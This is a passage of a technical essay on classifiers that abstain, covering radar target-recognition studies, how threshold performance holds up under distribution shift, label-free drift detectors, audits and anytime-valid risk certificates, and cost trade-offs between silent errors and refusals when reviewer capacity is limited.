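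Turnbaugh replaced this second limit with a comparison among the scores for a single vehicle. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two best scores and $s_{\min}$ is the worst, the classifier names a type when

$$\frac{s_1-s_2}{s_1-s_{\min}}>\gamma$$

Suppose the two highest scores are 0.48 and 0.42 and the lowest is 0.01. The gap between the top two is 0.06 and the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.47, so the ratio is 0.06/0.47, or about 13%. The classifier declares the target if $\gamma$ is 10% and abstains if $\gamma$ is 20%.

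Multiplying all of a vehicle's scores by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves this ratio unchanged. So a weaker signal that affected all the scores equally would not change the declaration rate, though it might push many vehicles past a fixed distance limit. But the ratio is little help in detecting unknown types. A vehicle can be far from every known type and still be clearly closest to one, so the system needs a separate out-of-library test.

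### Caps on errors instead of costs

It is hard to put a price on labelling a friendly vehicle hostile. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, developed a framework that needs no such price, and published it with Kenneth Bauer in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008). A computer searches over rejection thresholds, sensors and rules for combining sensors, and keeps only the combinations that meet the user's limits. The original objective was the rate of correct target declarations divided by the expected time needed. Turnbaugh maximized accuracy instead:

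$$\max_x\ \text{accuracy}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\text{crit}}(x)<\Pi_1,\quad E_{\text{non}}(x)<\Pi_2,\quad P_{\text{dec}}(x)>\Pi_3$$

Here $x$ stands for all the thresholds and other choices. A *critical error* mistakes a hostile vehicle for a friendly one or the reverse, and a *non-critical error* confuses two types on the same side. $P_{\text{dec}}$ is the declaration rate, so its limit sets a minimum coverage. The user can also set minimum rates for recognizing hostile vehicles and for spotting unknown types.

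Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, gives the critical error rate as a share of declarations. With $H$ for hostile vehicles and $F$ for friendly ones, it is

$$E_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P(H)\,P(\text{called friendly}\mid H)+P(F)\,P(\text{called hostile}\mid F)}{P_{\text{dec}}}$$

This is selective risk with only the worst errors counted, and it also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a system abstains on 40% of hostile vehicles and 40% of friendly ones, labels 5% of hostile vehicles friendly, and labels 2% of friendly vehicles hostile.

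| Vehicles present | Declaration rate | Critical errors per declaration | Share of "hostile" labels on friendly vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 60% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Nine friendly for each hostile | 60% | 3.8% | 24.7% |

The capped error rate improves and the declaration rate stays the same, yet a quarter of the vehicles now labeled "hostile" are friendly. A cap on the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong would catch this. Turnbaugh calls the accuracy of each label the warfighter's measure and the accuracy on each vehicle type the engineer's measure.

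The limits can leave few acceptable thresholds. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, extended the framework to unknown target types and tested two classifiers, one that modelled the sequence of radar looks at a vehicle and one that compared each vehicle with stored templates. In some cases, 25% of the threshold space met all the limits for the sequence classifier, but only 1% did for the template classifier. A larger acceptable region may leave more room for small changes in conditions, but the region can also move when conditions change, and its original size does not show how far.

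### Ten known vehicles

Turnbaugh's data came from an airborne radar that recorded 724 images of each vehicle type from all sides. Five of the ten known types counted as hostile, including a T-72 tank and a Scud missile launcher, and five as friendly, including an armoured personnel carrier and civilian trucks. The radar had two channels, HH (horizontally polarized waves) and VV (vertically polarized waves). Turnbaugh turned each image into a profile of echo strength against distance and compared the profile with templates for the known types. A fusion rule then combined the results from the two channels.

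Without abstention, averaging the two channels gave 76.8% accuracy. The next table shows results with abstention for four fusion rules. The Borda count sums each type's ranks across the channels. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the error rate by the declaration rate.

| Fusion rule | Declaration rate | Accuracy when declaring | Critical errors per declaration | Silent errors among all vehicles |
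|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.4% | 91.2% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Probabilistic neural network | 71.1% | 81.4% | 7.0% | 13% |
| Borda count | 95.9% | 73.1% | 11.6% | 26% |
| Bayesian network | 99.2% | 75.0% | 11.2% | 25% |

All four fusion rules used the same threshold, $\gamma=3\%$, but their declaration rates ranged from 58% to 99% because each rule spreads the scores differently. A software update that replaced the fusion rule would therefore require a new threshold, even with the same radar and vehicles.

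The 3% threshold was also the highest that Turnbaugh tried. This experiment maximized accuracy among declared vehicles without a coverage floor, so nothing in the search favored a lower threshold, and a higher one might have scored better. The 91.2% result is therefore one point on a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and an operator with a 60% coverage floor could not have used it. The Borda count is harder to justify at any floor up to 99%, since the Bayesian network declared more vehicles with higher accuracy and fewer critical errors.

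The published counts for averaging show what the refusals bought. Errors fell from 841 among 3,600 vehicle views without abstention to 198 with it, while the system refused about 1,490 views. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, about 43% of the refused views would have received a wrong label and 57% a correct one. (The runs differed slightly in how they simplified the radar profiles.)

The abstention rate also varied by vehicle type. The system abstained on about 60% of views of tracked vehicles but only 29% of views of wheeled ones. It declared 39% of the T-72 views and 77% of the Smerch rocket launcher views. A unit facing mostly tanks would therefore have had a much lower declaration rate than the overall 58%, even with the same radar and threshold.

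### Five unknown vehicles

Turnbaugh then added five types that the classifier had not seen in training, including another armoured vehicle and a missile reloading truck. Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, had earlier tried to spot them with a detector trained to treat regions of feature space without known vehicles as out-of-library. The detector was right only about half the time, even at a favourable viewing direction, because the known and unknown vehicles overlapped in the features it used.

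Leap also repeated Friend's method with several radar looks at each vehicle. With more looks, the method detected more unknown vehicles but also rejected more known ones. With the HH channel, the overall accuracy of out-of-library decisions fell from 70% with one look to 59% with ten.

Turnbaugh instead trained a separate detector for each known type, using the other nine known types as stand-ins for unknown vehicles. The better version was right 80.6% of the time in a test with 360 views of the known type and 1,800 views of unknown types, but rejecting every view would have been right 83.3% of the time. The counts in the dissertation show that the detectors accepted only 9% of the views of the known type and rejected 95% of the views of unknown types.

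Turnbaugh used this detector in the final composite system. If it had been equally strict there, few known vehicles would have received a type label, yet the published declaration rates are all above 54%. Either the detector behaved differently in the full system, or the rates exclude vehicles it had already rejected. In the second case, true coverage of known vehicles would be lower than the published rates.

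### From 8 degrees to 10 degrees

The main test of changed conditions varied the depression angle, the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal. The intended angle was 6 to 8 degrees for the training images, though the actual angles ranged from 4 to 9. The intended angle for the new test images was 10 degrees, so the change was small.

The table below shows some of Turnbaugh's published results for Friend's system and the composite system. Each cell gives the nominal result first, then the result at 10 degrees. "Fused" means the system combined both channels, by averaging in Friend's system and with a probabilistic neural network in the composite.

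| System and channel | Looks | Critical errors | Non-critical errors | Declaration rate | Unknown types spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, HH | 2 | 0.3%, 0.7% | 6.6%, 6.6% | 55.9%, 50.3% | 35%, 20% |
| Friend, VV | 5 | 3.2%, 2.0% | 5.2%, 5.9% | 95.8%, 50.2% | 35%, 28% |
| Friend, HH | 10 | 2.7%, 0.9% | 3.2%, 10.2% | 98.8%, 52.2% | 46%, 35% |
| Friend, fused | 10 | 4.0%, 3.9% | 4.5%, 6.8% | 97.6%, 68.2% | 50%, 36% |
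| Composite, HH | 1 | 8.1%, 9.1% | 9.9%, – | 55.4%, 54.4% | 66%, 53% |
| Composite, VV | 1 | 5.1%, 8.9% | 8.5%, 8.4% | 57.1%, 56.2% | 61%, 52% |
| Composite, fused | 5 | 0.9%, 1.2% | 0.8%, 1.7% | 58.8%, 69.8% | 86%, 78% |
| Composite, fused | 10 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 72.3%, 71.0% | 95%, 88% |

(The dash replaces a printed value of 81%, which is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

The declaration rate of Friend's system fell in all nine published comparisons, by 6 to 47 percentage points, and its critical error rate fell in seven. If the thresholds had stayed the same, this would be a good sign for safety, because the system would have abstained more at the unfamiliar angle instead of making more critical errors.

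Friend's thresholds were almost certainly re-optimized with labelled images from the new angle. At 10 degrees, the three lowest rates for recognizing hostile vehicles are 85.01%, 85.02% and 85.16%, and the three lowest declaration rates are 50.17%, 50.33% and 50.69%. Rates cluster like this when an optimizer has to keep them above minimums of 85% and 50%, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern from fixed thresholds. The table's title also calls these "optimization results".

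It is unclear whether the composite system's thresholds were frozen. Its table has a similar title, but three of its rates for recognizing hostile vehicles with one look are 83.6%, 84.7% and 84.9%. A search that enforced an 85% floor would have rejected those settings. Turnbaugh says that the classifiers were trained under nominal conditions and tested under extended ones, but does not say when the thresholds were set.

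The composite's critical error rates also conflict with other columns in the same table. Each declared vehicle either gets a label from the correct side or counts as a critical error. With one HH look at 10 degrees, 83.6% of hostile vehicles and 82.7% of friendly ones got a label from the correct side, so critical errors should make up about 17% of declarations, but the table lists 9.1%. The same check at the nominal angle gives between 7% and 9%, which agrees with the published 8.1%. Different denominators might explain the discrepancy, but the true rate at 10 degrees may have been well above the 10% cap that Turnbaugh used in an earlier experiment. The critical error rates of zero for ten looks are also doubtful, because some of the same rows show 2% of hostile vehicles with a friendly label.

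These tables therefore cannot show how an old threshold performs at a new angle. Friend's results are closer to a redrawn risk-coverage curve, since they show what an operator could achieve with labelled images from the new conditions. Even after a small change in geometry, some of the re-optimized systems declared only about half as many vehicles as before. An operator without such labels would have to use the old thresholds and might get more critical errors, more refusals or both.

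### More recent radar evidence

A later experiment comes closer to testing a frozen threshold. In *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize six vehicle types and reject four others. They used the same training images for both test conditions, one with a depression angle similar to that of the training images and one with a more different angle. Each table cell gives the result for the similar angle first.

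| Training setting | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 samples | 89.8%, 94.8% | 7.6%, 11.5% |
| 100 samples | 97.9%, 97.0% | 0.4%, 8.0% |

With 100 samples, the change of angle hardly affected how many known vehicles the network accepted, but it made the network accept unknown vehicles about 20 times as often. If known and unknown vehicles were equally common, coverage would rise from 49% to 53%, so an operator watching only coverage would see little reason for concern. But the share of accepted vehicles that belonged to unknown types would rise from 0.4% to 7.6%.

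Increasing the training data from 20 to 100 samples cut the acceptance of unknown vehicles by 95% under similar conditions, but by only 30% at the new angle. A system can therefore look increasingly safe in nominal tests without becoming much safer under other conditions. Wang and colleagues do not report an overall declaration rate, so the coverage figures above depend on the assumed mix.

Recent work has not made coverage a standard measure. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) surveys about 260 contributions and names four criteria for judging a system: accuracy, generalization, robustness and efficiency. Robustness includes stable performance despite changes in pose, noise or jamming. Accuracy includes precision, the share of declared targets that are correct, but none of the four criteria includes a declaration rate. A system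 could therefore do well on accuracy under changed conditions without anyone knowing how many targets it would decline at its old threshold.

The recent satellite studies of SHRUG-FM and the smoke classifier have a similar gap, because neither reports both coverage and selective risk at the same threshold before and after a shift.

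## Detecting drift and resetting the threshold

An operator who keeps an old threshold has to monitor the running system to tell whether that threshold still works. Most signals for this do not require labels. Each of these misses some kinds of shift, and none of them detects a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same.

### Abstention rate and scores

Tracking the abstention rate only requires counting refusals. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, the classifier answered 77.3% of validation inputs. In a sample of 100 new inputs, that figure would typically vary by about four percentage points by chance, so a few hundred inputs would be enough to detect the fall to 63.7% in case A or 45.2% in case B. Counting refusals would not detect case D, however many inputs are counted, because coverage does not change.

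The full distribution of scores contains more information. In case D the standard deviation falls from 1.17 to 1.05, and a test of the spread would have an 80% chance of detecting this after about 400 inputs. Two common general-purpose methods are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and CUSUM, which adds up how far each new score lies from the usual average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. CUSUM would miss case D because the average hardly moves.

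A change in scores does not show that errors have become more common. Case B, for example, would trigger both methods even though its risk is lower than before.

### Predicted-label frequencies

Label-prior shift may barely change the scores, but it does change the mix of predicted labels. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of vans and 90% of lorries correctly. At the freight depot, lorries go from half of all vehicles to nine in ten, and the share of "lorry" labels rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Among 50 vehicles, that means 41 "lorry" labels instead of 25. The chi-squared statistic squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

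$$\frac{(41-25)^2}{25}+\frac{(9-25)^2}{25}=20.5$$

Without a shift, the statistic exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time. The operator can also calculate the true share of lorries from the classifier's labels, (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9, and use it to reweight the calibration data.

Saeed and colleagues compared this test with other detectors on their two fine-tuned language models. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 from a shifted set. They set the alarm limits so that at most 5% of simulated unshifted streams would cause an alarm. The table gives the percentage of streams that caused an alarm, first for the smaller model and then the larger. The last column comes from fresh unshifted streams.

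| Detector | New task or subject | Requests that may fit no listed intent | Changed class frequencies | Altered options | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, largest probability | 98, 97 | 98, 94 | 0, 0 | 34, 8 | 2, 5 |
| CUSUM, entropy | 33, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |
| CUSUM, distance from familiar inputs | 97, 98 | 98, 98 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 6, 5 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, learned score | 97, 99 | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 31, 33 | 3, 7 |
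| Chi-squared, predicted labels | 97, 94 | 94, 98 | 95, 99 | 70, 64 | 6, 10 |

The predicted-label test detected almost all the changes in class frequency, after about 36 inputs, and the other detectors found none. When only half of the later inputs came from the shifted set, it still detected 80% and 86% of the changes. However, these shifts did little harm. Average selective risk on the imbalanced news sets stayed within the 10% target, so most of these alarms would have been for changes that needed no response.

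The test also misses drift that leaves the label counts unchanged, as when haze makes the classifier mistake equal numbers of vans for lorries and lorries for vans. Harmless variation, such as a morning rush of lorries, can cause alarms. Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high for streams this short. If it applies to every 400 inputs, a camera that sends 10,000 patches a day would cause one or two false alarms daily.

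### Models trained to disagree

A more elaborate signal comes from training new models. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a practical test on the idea behind Rejectron, the algorithm that looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. Their test, the Detectron, has three steps:

1. Train a few classifiers to label the training data correctly but to disagree with the deployed classifier on as many of the new, unlabelled inputs as possible.
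2. Repeat this 100 times with held-out samples of old inputs, to find out how much disagreement arises without a shift.
3. Report a shift if the disagreement on the new inputs exceeds that in 95% of these runs.

If the training data determine the right labels for the new inputs, a classifier that fits those data can rarely disagree with the original classifier on them. To keep the push for disagreement from worsening the fit, Ginsberg and colleagues weighted each of the $m$ new inputs by $1/(m+1)$, so that all the disagreements together count for less than one training example.

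The test needed very few new inputs to detect a shift. The next table shows how often a version based on the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities did so with 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The last column is for an ordinary test on the deployed network's softmax outputs.

| New data | Detectron | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again | 35%, 56%, 92% | 7%, 5%, 12% |
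| Tissue slides from another hospital | 97%, 100%, 100% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 45%, 88%, 100% | 13%, 22%, 46% |

Accuracy dropped on all three new datasets, so the experiment does not show whether the test ignores harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposed a method meant to flag only shifts that make the model worse. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposed a new loss for training the disagreeing models. It differs from the 2022 loss only when there are more than two classes.

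Disagreement between models cannot reveal a conditional shift, because all the models learned from the same labels, collected before the shift. If a bus company adopts the colours of delivery vans, the models may all agree that its buses are vans. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls it impossible in general to account for lost accuracy without labels, and evaluates its method on simulated covariate shifts.

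### Auditing the answers

Only labels for accepted answers measure selective risk directly. Suppose the risk was 2% at deployment and the operator wants to know whether it has reached 5%. An auditor checks a random sample of answers and raises an alarm at a fixed number of errors. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm in each case:

| Answers audited | Errors that cause an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 2% risk | Chance of an alarm at 5% risk |
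|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5% | 56% |
| 200 | 8 or more | 5% | 79% |
| 300 | 11 or more | 4% | 89% |

With 100 labels, the operator therefore has little better than an even chance of detecting a risk that has more than doubled. But if the operator audits one answer in 20, the classifier gives 6,000 answers by the time 300 labels are collected. At 5% risk, about 300 of those answers are silent errors, and the audit finds about 15 of them.

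The sample must be random. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) label a uniform random sample from a window of recent inputs, compute an upper bound on the window's error rate, and switch to a fallback when the bound exceeds the target. Their guarantee depends on uniform sampling. An auditor who favors doubtful-looking answers will find more errors, but the sample's error rate will overstate the risk unless the auditor weights each answer to account for its chance of selection.

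A random audit can still miss a failure in one class. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs. With one threshold for all classes, its prediction sets contained the correct label 98% of the time on average, but only 19% of the time for the worst of the 65 classes.

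Analysts often label refused inputs in the course of handling them, but these labels give no direct evidence about accepted answers, so they can't replace an audit of those answers. In the worked example, the classifier refuses 227 of 1,000 inputs and would have mislabeled 84 of them. The analyst would find the same 84 errors whether 16 or all 773 of the accepted answers were wrong.

Labels for refused inputs help an analyst decide whether to lower the threshold. In case B, where every score fell by 1, the classifier's predictions are correct for about 96% of the refused inputs scoring between 0 and 1. An analyst with labels for these inputs would soon notice that the classifier was refusing inputs it could classify correctly.

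### What a reset achieved

Priye and colleagues tested several ways of responding to a shift, using five models that match requests to a list of intents. They measured *precision*, which is one minus selective risk, and aimed for at least 90%. In one experiment, they created a label-prior shift by raising the share of requests with no matching intent to 30%. In the other, they created a conditional shift by turning some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs.

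| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| Same | Reweight with the exact class ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same | Reweight with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Confident answers become wrong, severity 5% | Recalibrate on fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Same, severity 10% | Recalibrate on fresh labels | – | 0% |

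Reweighting with exact ratios met the target, but the system then refused more than half of all requests. Reweighting also shrinks the calibration set. Priye and colleagues kept calibration examples at random in proportion to their weights, and if 6% of those examples originally fitted no intent, as in their evaluation data, only about a fifth would remain. With estimated ratios, the system missed the target. It gave about 23 more answers per 100 requests than with exact ratios, and roughly six of those extra answers were wrong.

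Reweighting cannot help with the conditional shift, because the inputs have not changed and every weight is 1. Fresh labels did help at 5% severity, but coverage fell by about half. At 10% severity, no run produced a certificate. That was probably the right outcome rather than the result of too few labels, because no threshold keeps the risk safely below 10% once one in ten confident answers is wrong.

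Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. If the probes include unlabelled traffic, the monitor had only about 100 labels, and it had to split its false-alarm allowance across all the checks. The low detection rate is then unsurprising, because 100 labels separate 2% from 5% poorly even in a single check.

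Saeed and colleagues tried a response that needs no new labels. After an alarm, their system switched to a stricter threshold certified in advance. On the MMLU knowledge questions, the share of streams with a risk above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On requests that may fit no listed intent, the smaller model's coverage fell from 14% to 5%, and the share of streams with a risk above the target rose from 20% to 38%. A stricter threshold helps only if the score still ranks the new errors low.

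### Checking again and again

An ordinary certificate with a 5% failure probability covers one calculation on one set of labels. If an operator recertified every week on fresh labels and each certificate had the full 5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year would be 93%. Pooling new labels with old ones makes the weekly results dependent on each other but does not solve the problem. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) proved that, for prediction sets whose threshold leaves a safety margin below the target, the true error rate is certain to exceed the target at some point if the margin shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Standard margins shrink faster than this.

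An *anytime-valid* bound limits the chance of ever being wrong, however often the operator looks. It costs less than one might expect. For a 10% target and a 10% failure probability, the formulas that Hultberg and colleagues compare give these margins:

| Labels | Margin for a single check | Anytime-valid margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

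As with conformal risk control, the guarantee does not carry over to selective risk, because the proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) therefore runs a separate test for each threshold, using only the inputs the classifier would answer at that threshold.

One can picture such a test as a bet. Start with a capital of 1 and audit random answers one at a time. To certify a risk of at most 5% when the true risk is probably about 2%, multiply the capital by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 after each error and by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.032 after each correct answer. If the risk is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is

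$$0.05\times\frac{0.02}{0.05}+0.95\times\frac{0.98}{0.95}=1$$

and if the risk is higher, it is below 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, capital that is not expected to grow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore look after every label and issue the certificate as soon as the capital reaches 20. This takes 97 answers without an error, or 127 with one, whereas the exact bound for a single planned check needs 59 or 93. At a true risk of 2%, it takes about 250 answers on average.

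Inverting the bet's multipliers produces an alarm for risk above 2%. The capital now grows by a factor of 2.5 after each error and shrinks by about 3% after each correct answer. As long as the risk stays at or below 2%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even over many years. If the risk is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after about 185 answers on average. The alarm is slower if the risk rises after a long period of low risk. After 300 answers at 2% risk, the capital has typically shrunk to about 1/38 of its starting value, and recovering takes about 220 more answers at 5% risk. A CUSUM version never lets the capital fall below 1, which removes this delay but makes an eventual false alarm certain.

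An operator who wants to choose among several thresholds must split the failure probability among them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps an anytime-valid bound for each threshold on a fixed grid and always uses the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. With ten thresholds, the capital in the example has to reach 200, which takes 171 answers without an error. Old labels are also a problem if conditions keep drifting, because a low error rate in spring can hide a high one in summer in the running total. Using only a window of recent labels avoids this but leaves fewer labels for the bound.

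### How many labels a reset needs

Some targets are out of reach whatever the number of labels. If the classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all new inputs, even a score that refuses only wrong predictions has to refuse at least

$$\frac{\mu-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

of them to bring selective risk down to $\lambda$. For an error rate of 30% and a 5% target, that is 26%. A small random audit of all inputs, answered or not, is enough to estimate $\mu$ and rule out a coverage floor of, say, 80%.

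If the operator chooses a single new threshold in advance and its true risk is 2%, the exact test requires 234 labeled accepted answers for an 80% chance of certifying a 5% risk target.

Separate thresholds for each class need far more. Han and colleagues worked out the cost for prediction sets that must contain the correct label at least 90% of the time in every class. Their figures concern interval coverage, not selective risk, but the need to split the failure probability among classes is the same. For $K$ classes, a miss rate $\alpha$ and a joint failure probability $\delta$, a class gets a usable threshold only if it has at least

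$$\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labels. With fewer, the method has to include that class in every prediction set. For the four vehicle types and a 5% failure probability, the minimum is 49 labels per class. For a 60-class dataset of human actions it is 74 per class, or 4,440 in total.

The minimum gives a valid but crude threshold. On the action data, 79 labels per class produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds without a joint guarantee, and 149 labels still produced sets more than twice as large. To get every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the total number of labels has to grow in proportion to $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$. Han and colleagues proved that no method with class sample sizes fixed in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed, and doubling the number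 of classes slightly more than doubles it.

Rare classes require more labeling. If one vehicle in 20 is a bus, an auditor has to label about 980 random patches to find 49 buses. Searching only the patches classified as buses would be quicker, but would miss any that were misclassified. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed at least 91 labels. Han and colleagues drew 345 × 91 labels at random from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

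Resetting the threshold with few labels can leave a model refusing too often or making too many errors. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new data and then certified a threshold for each new dataset with 160 labels and a 10% risk target. This worked well on the requests that may fit no listed intent, where the larger model had refused everything and now answered 67%, with a risk of 3.5%. Both models still refused every bank request, although the larger one was right on 68% of them. On the financial tweets, the smaller model gave five answers, two of them wrong, and the larger gave 22, six of them wrong. The smaller model also exceeded the target on the original tasks, with a risk of 11.6%.

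## Choosing between silent errors and excessive refusals

An operator can use labels from the new conditions to find out which combinations of coverage and selective risk are available. Choosing between them depends on how harmful a silent error is compared with a refusal, and the harm from a refusal depends on what happens to the input next.

### Pricing the four cases

Suppose that, for the classifier with normally distributed scores, a silent error costs 10 and a refusal costs 1. Chow's rule then tells it to answer when the chance of error is below 10%, which on the validation data means a score above 1. The engineers' threshold was therefore the best possible one before the shift. If an error costs $c$ and a refusal 1, the average cost per input is

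$$(1-\phi)+c\,\phi R$$

| Case | Refusals per 1,000 | Silent errors per 1,000 | Cost at the old threshold | Best threshold | Cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 227 | 16 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 |
| A | 363 | 48 | 0.84 | 1.675 | 0.69 |
| B | 548 | 2 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.39 |
| C | 159 | 252 | 2.68 | refuse everything | 1.00 |
| D | 227 | 184 | 2.07 | 3.55 | 0.99 |

Refusing every input has a cost of 1.00 in every case. The formula gives a lower cost exactly when $R<1/c$, so with $c=10$ the classifier is worth running only while its selective risk is below 10%. In case D, even the best threshold lowers the cost by only 1% compared with refusing everything, because the classifier then answers only about 5% of inputs.

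The operator doesn't always need to know exactly how much worse an error is than a refusal. At the old threshold, switching the classifier off is better if an error is more than 3.3 times as bad as a refusal in case C, 4.2 times in case D, 13 times in case A and 199 times in case B. Any estimate between 5 and 12 therefore leads to the same decisions, which are to switch it off in C and D and keep it on in A and B.

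### Raising the threshold

Operators who suspect a rise in errors usually raise the threshold. Suppose an operator without labels raises it to 1.675, the best value for case A. The loss falls from 0.84 to 0.69 in case A but rises from 0.57 to 0.78 in case B, where the classifier was already refusing too much. In cases C and D it falls to 2.25 and 1.51, still well above the loss from refusing everything.

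The remedy therefore works well only in case A, which an operator cannot identify without labels for accepted answers.

### Three policies

One policy is to hold selective risk at its old level and let coverage fall. This makes most sense when errors are irreversible, nobody downstream will catch them, and a competent person handles every refused case. It doesn't require putting a number on the harm of an error. However, a classifier can stay within the risk limit by answering almost nothing, which Liu and colleagues call "vacuously safe".

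A second policy is to set a coverage floor and refuse the whole task if the classifier cannot meet it at an acceptable risk. This suits an organization that has planned its staffing around a certain amount of automation and would find a system that answers a third of inputs hardly worth maintaining. The policy also forces an explicit decision to stop, whereas under a risk cap the system may answer fewer and fewer inputs until it is useless, without anyone noticing. The option to refuse the task is essential because an operator who instead lowers the threshold to maintain coverage will let through more errors.

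The third policy is to minimize expected loss. It adapts to each case, and no other policy can do better if the losses assigned to errors and refusals are right. But someone has to assign those losses, and the simple formula assumes that the five-hundredth refusal of the day does as much harm as the first. It also treats all errors alike, which is why the radar researchers capped critical errors separately.

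The table gives the cost of each policy if the operator has enough labels to carry it out.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold selective risk at 2.1% | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hold coverage at 77.3% whatever the risk | 1.31 | 0.39 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Hold coverage at 77.3%, or refuse the task if risk exceeds 10% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimize expected cost | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

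Holding risk constant comes very close to the minimum loss here, but only because each error adds a large loss. If an error added 3 instead of 10, holding risk constant in case A would give a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.51 at the best threshold.

### When reviewers are few

Suppose the camera sends 1,000 patches during a ten-hour day and one analyst can check 500 of them, at an average of 72 seconds each. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

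$$\text{wait}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+v^2}{2}\times\text{average review time}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the analyst's capacity in use, and $v$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The formula assumes patches arrive at random moments. When $v=1$, the middle factor is 1.

| Refusals per day | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 227 (validation) | 45% | 1 minute |
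| 363 (case A) | 73% | 3 minutes |
| 454 (double the validation figure) | 91% | 12 minutes |
| 548 (case B) | 110% | grows without limit |

Doubling the refusals makes the wait twelve times as long. In case B the backlog grows by 48 patches a day. After 20 working days it reaches 960, and a new patch then waits almost two days. (The wait is the backlog divided by the number of reviews completed per day.)

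The limit on the analyst's capacity changes the choice of policy. In case A, holding the risk at 2.1% means 628 refusals a day and minimizing the simple cost means 547, both more than the analyst can handle. A threshold of 1.35 gives 454 refusals and a selective risk of 4.9%. This corresponds to a coverage floor of about 55%, set by the analyst's capacity, and raises the cost only slightly, from the unconstrained minimum of 0.69 to 0.72. Using the old coverage of 77% as the floor would raise it to 1.31.

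Time limits tighten the constraint. If a patch is useless after ten minutes and review times are exponentially distributed, about 0.5% of refusals expire at the validation load, but 42% do when refusals double. A risk cap doesn't count these expired patches because they are not errors. An operator who minimizes total loss has to assign each expired refusal the same loss as having no answer at all.

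Overloaded reviewers may also check less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model of reviewing AI drafts, time spent on one item delays all the others, so as congestion grows, the best strategy is to let more low-risk items through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. There is little direct evidence from real reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist's critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was usual, but that is one incident, and the paper's own tests use simulated reviewers.

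*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends that an organization plot its error rates against daily workload for each type of task, cap the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and plant known errors to detect any later decline in performance.

### When reviewers make mistakes

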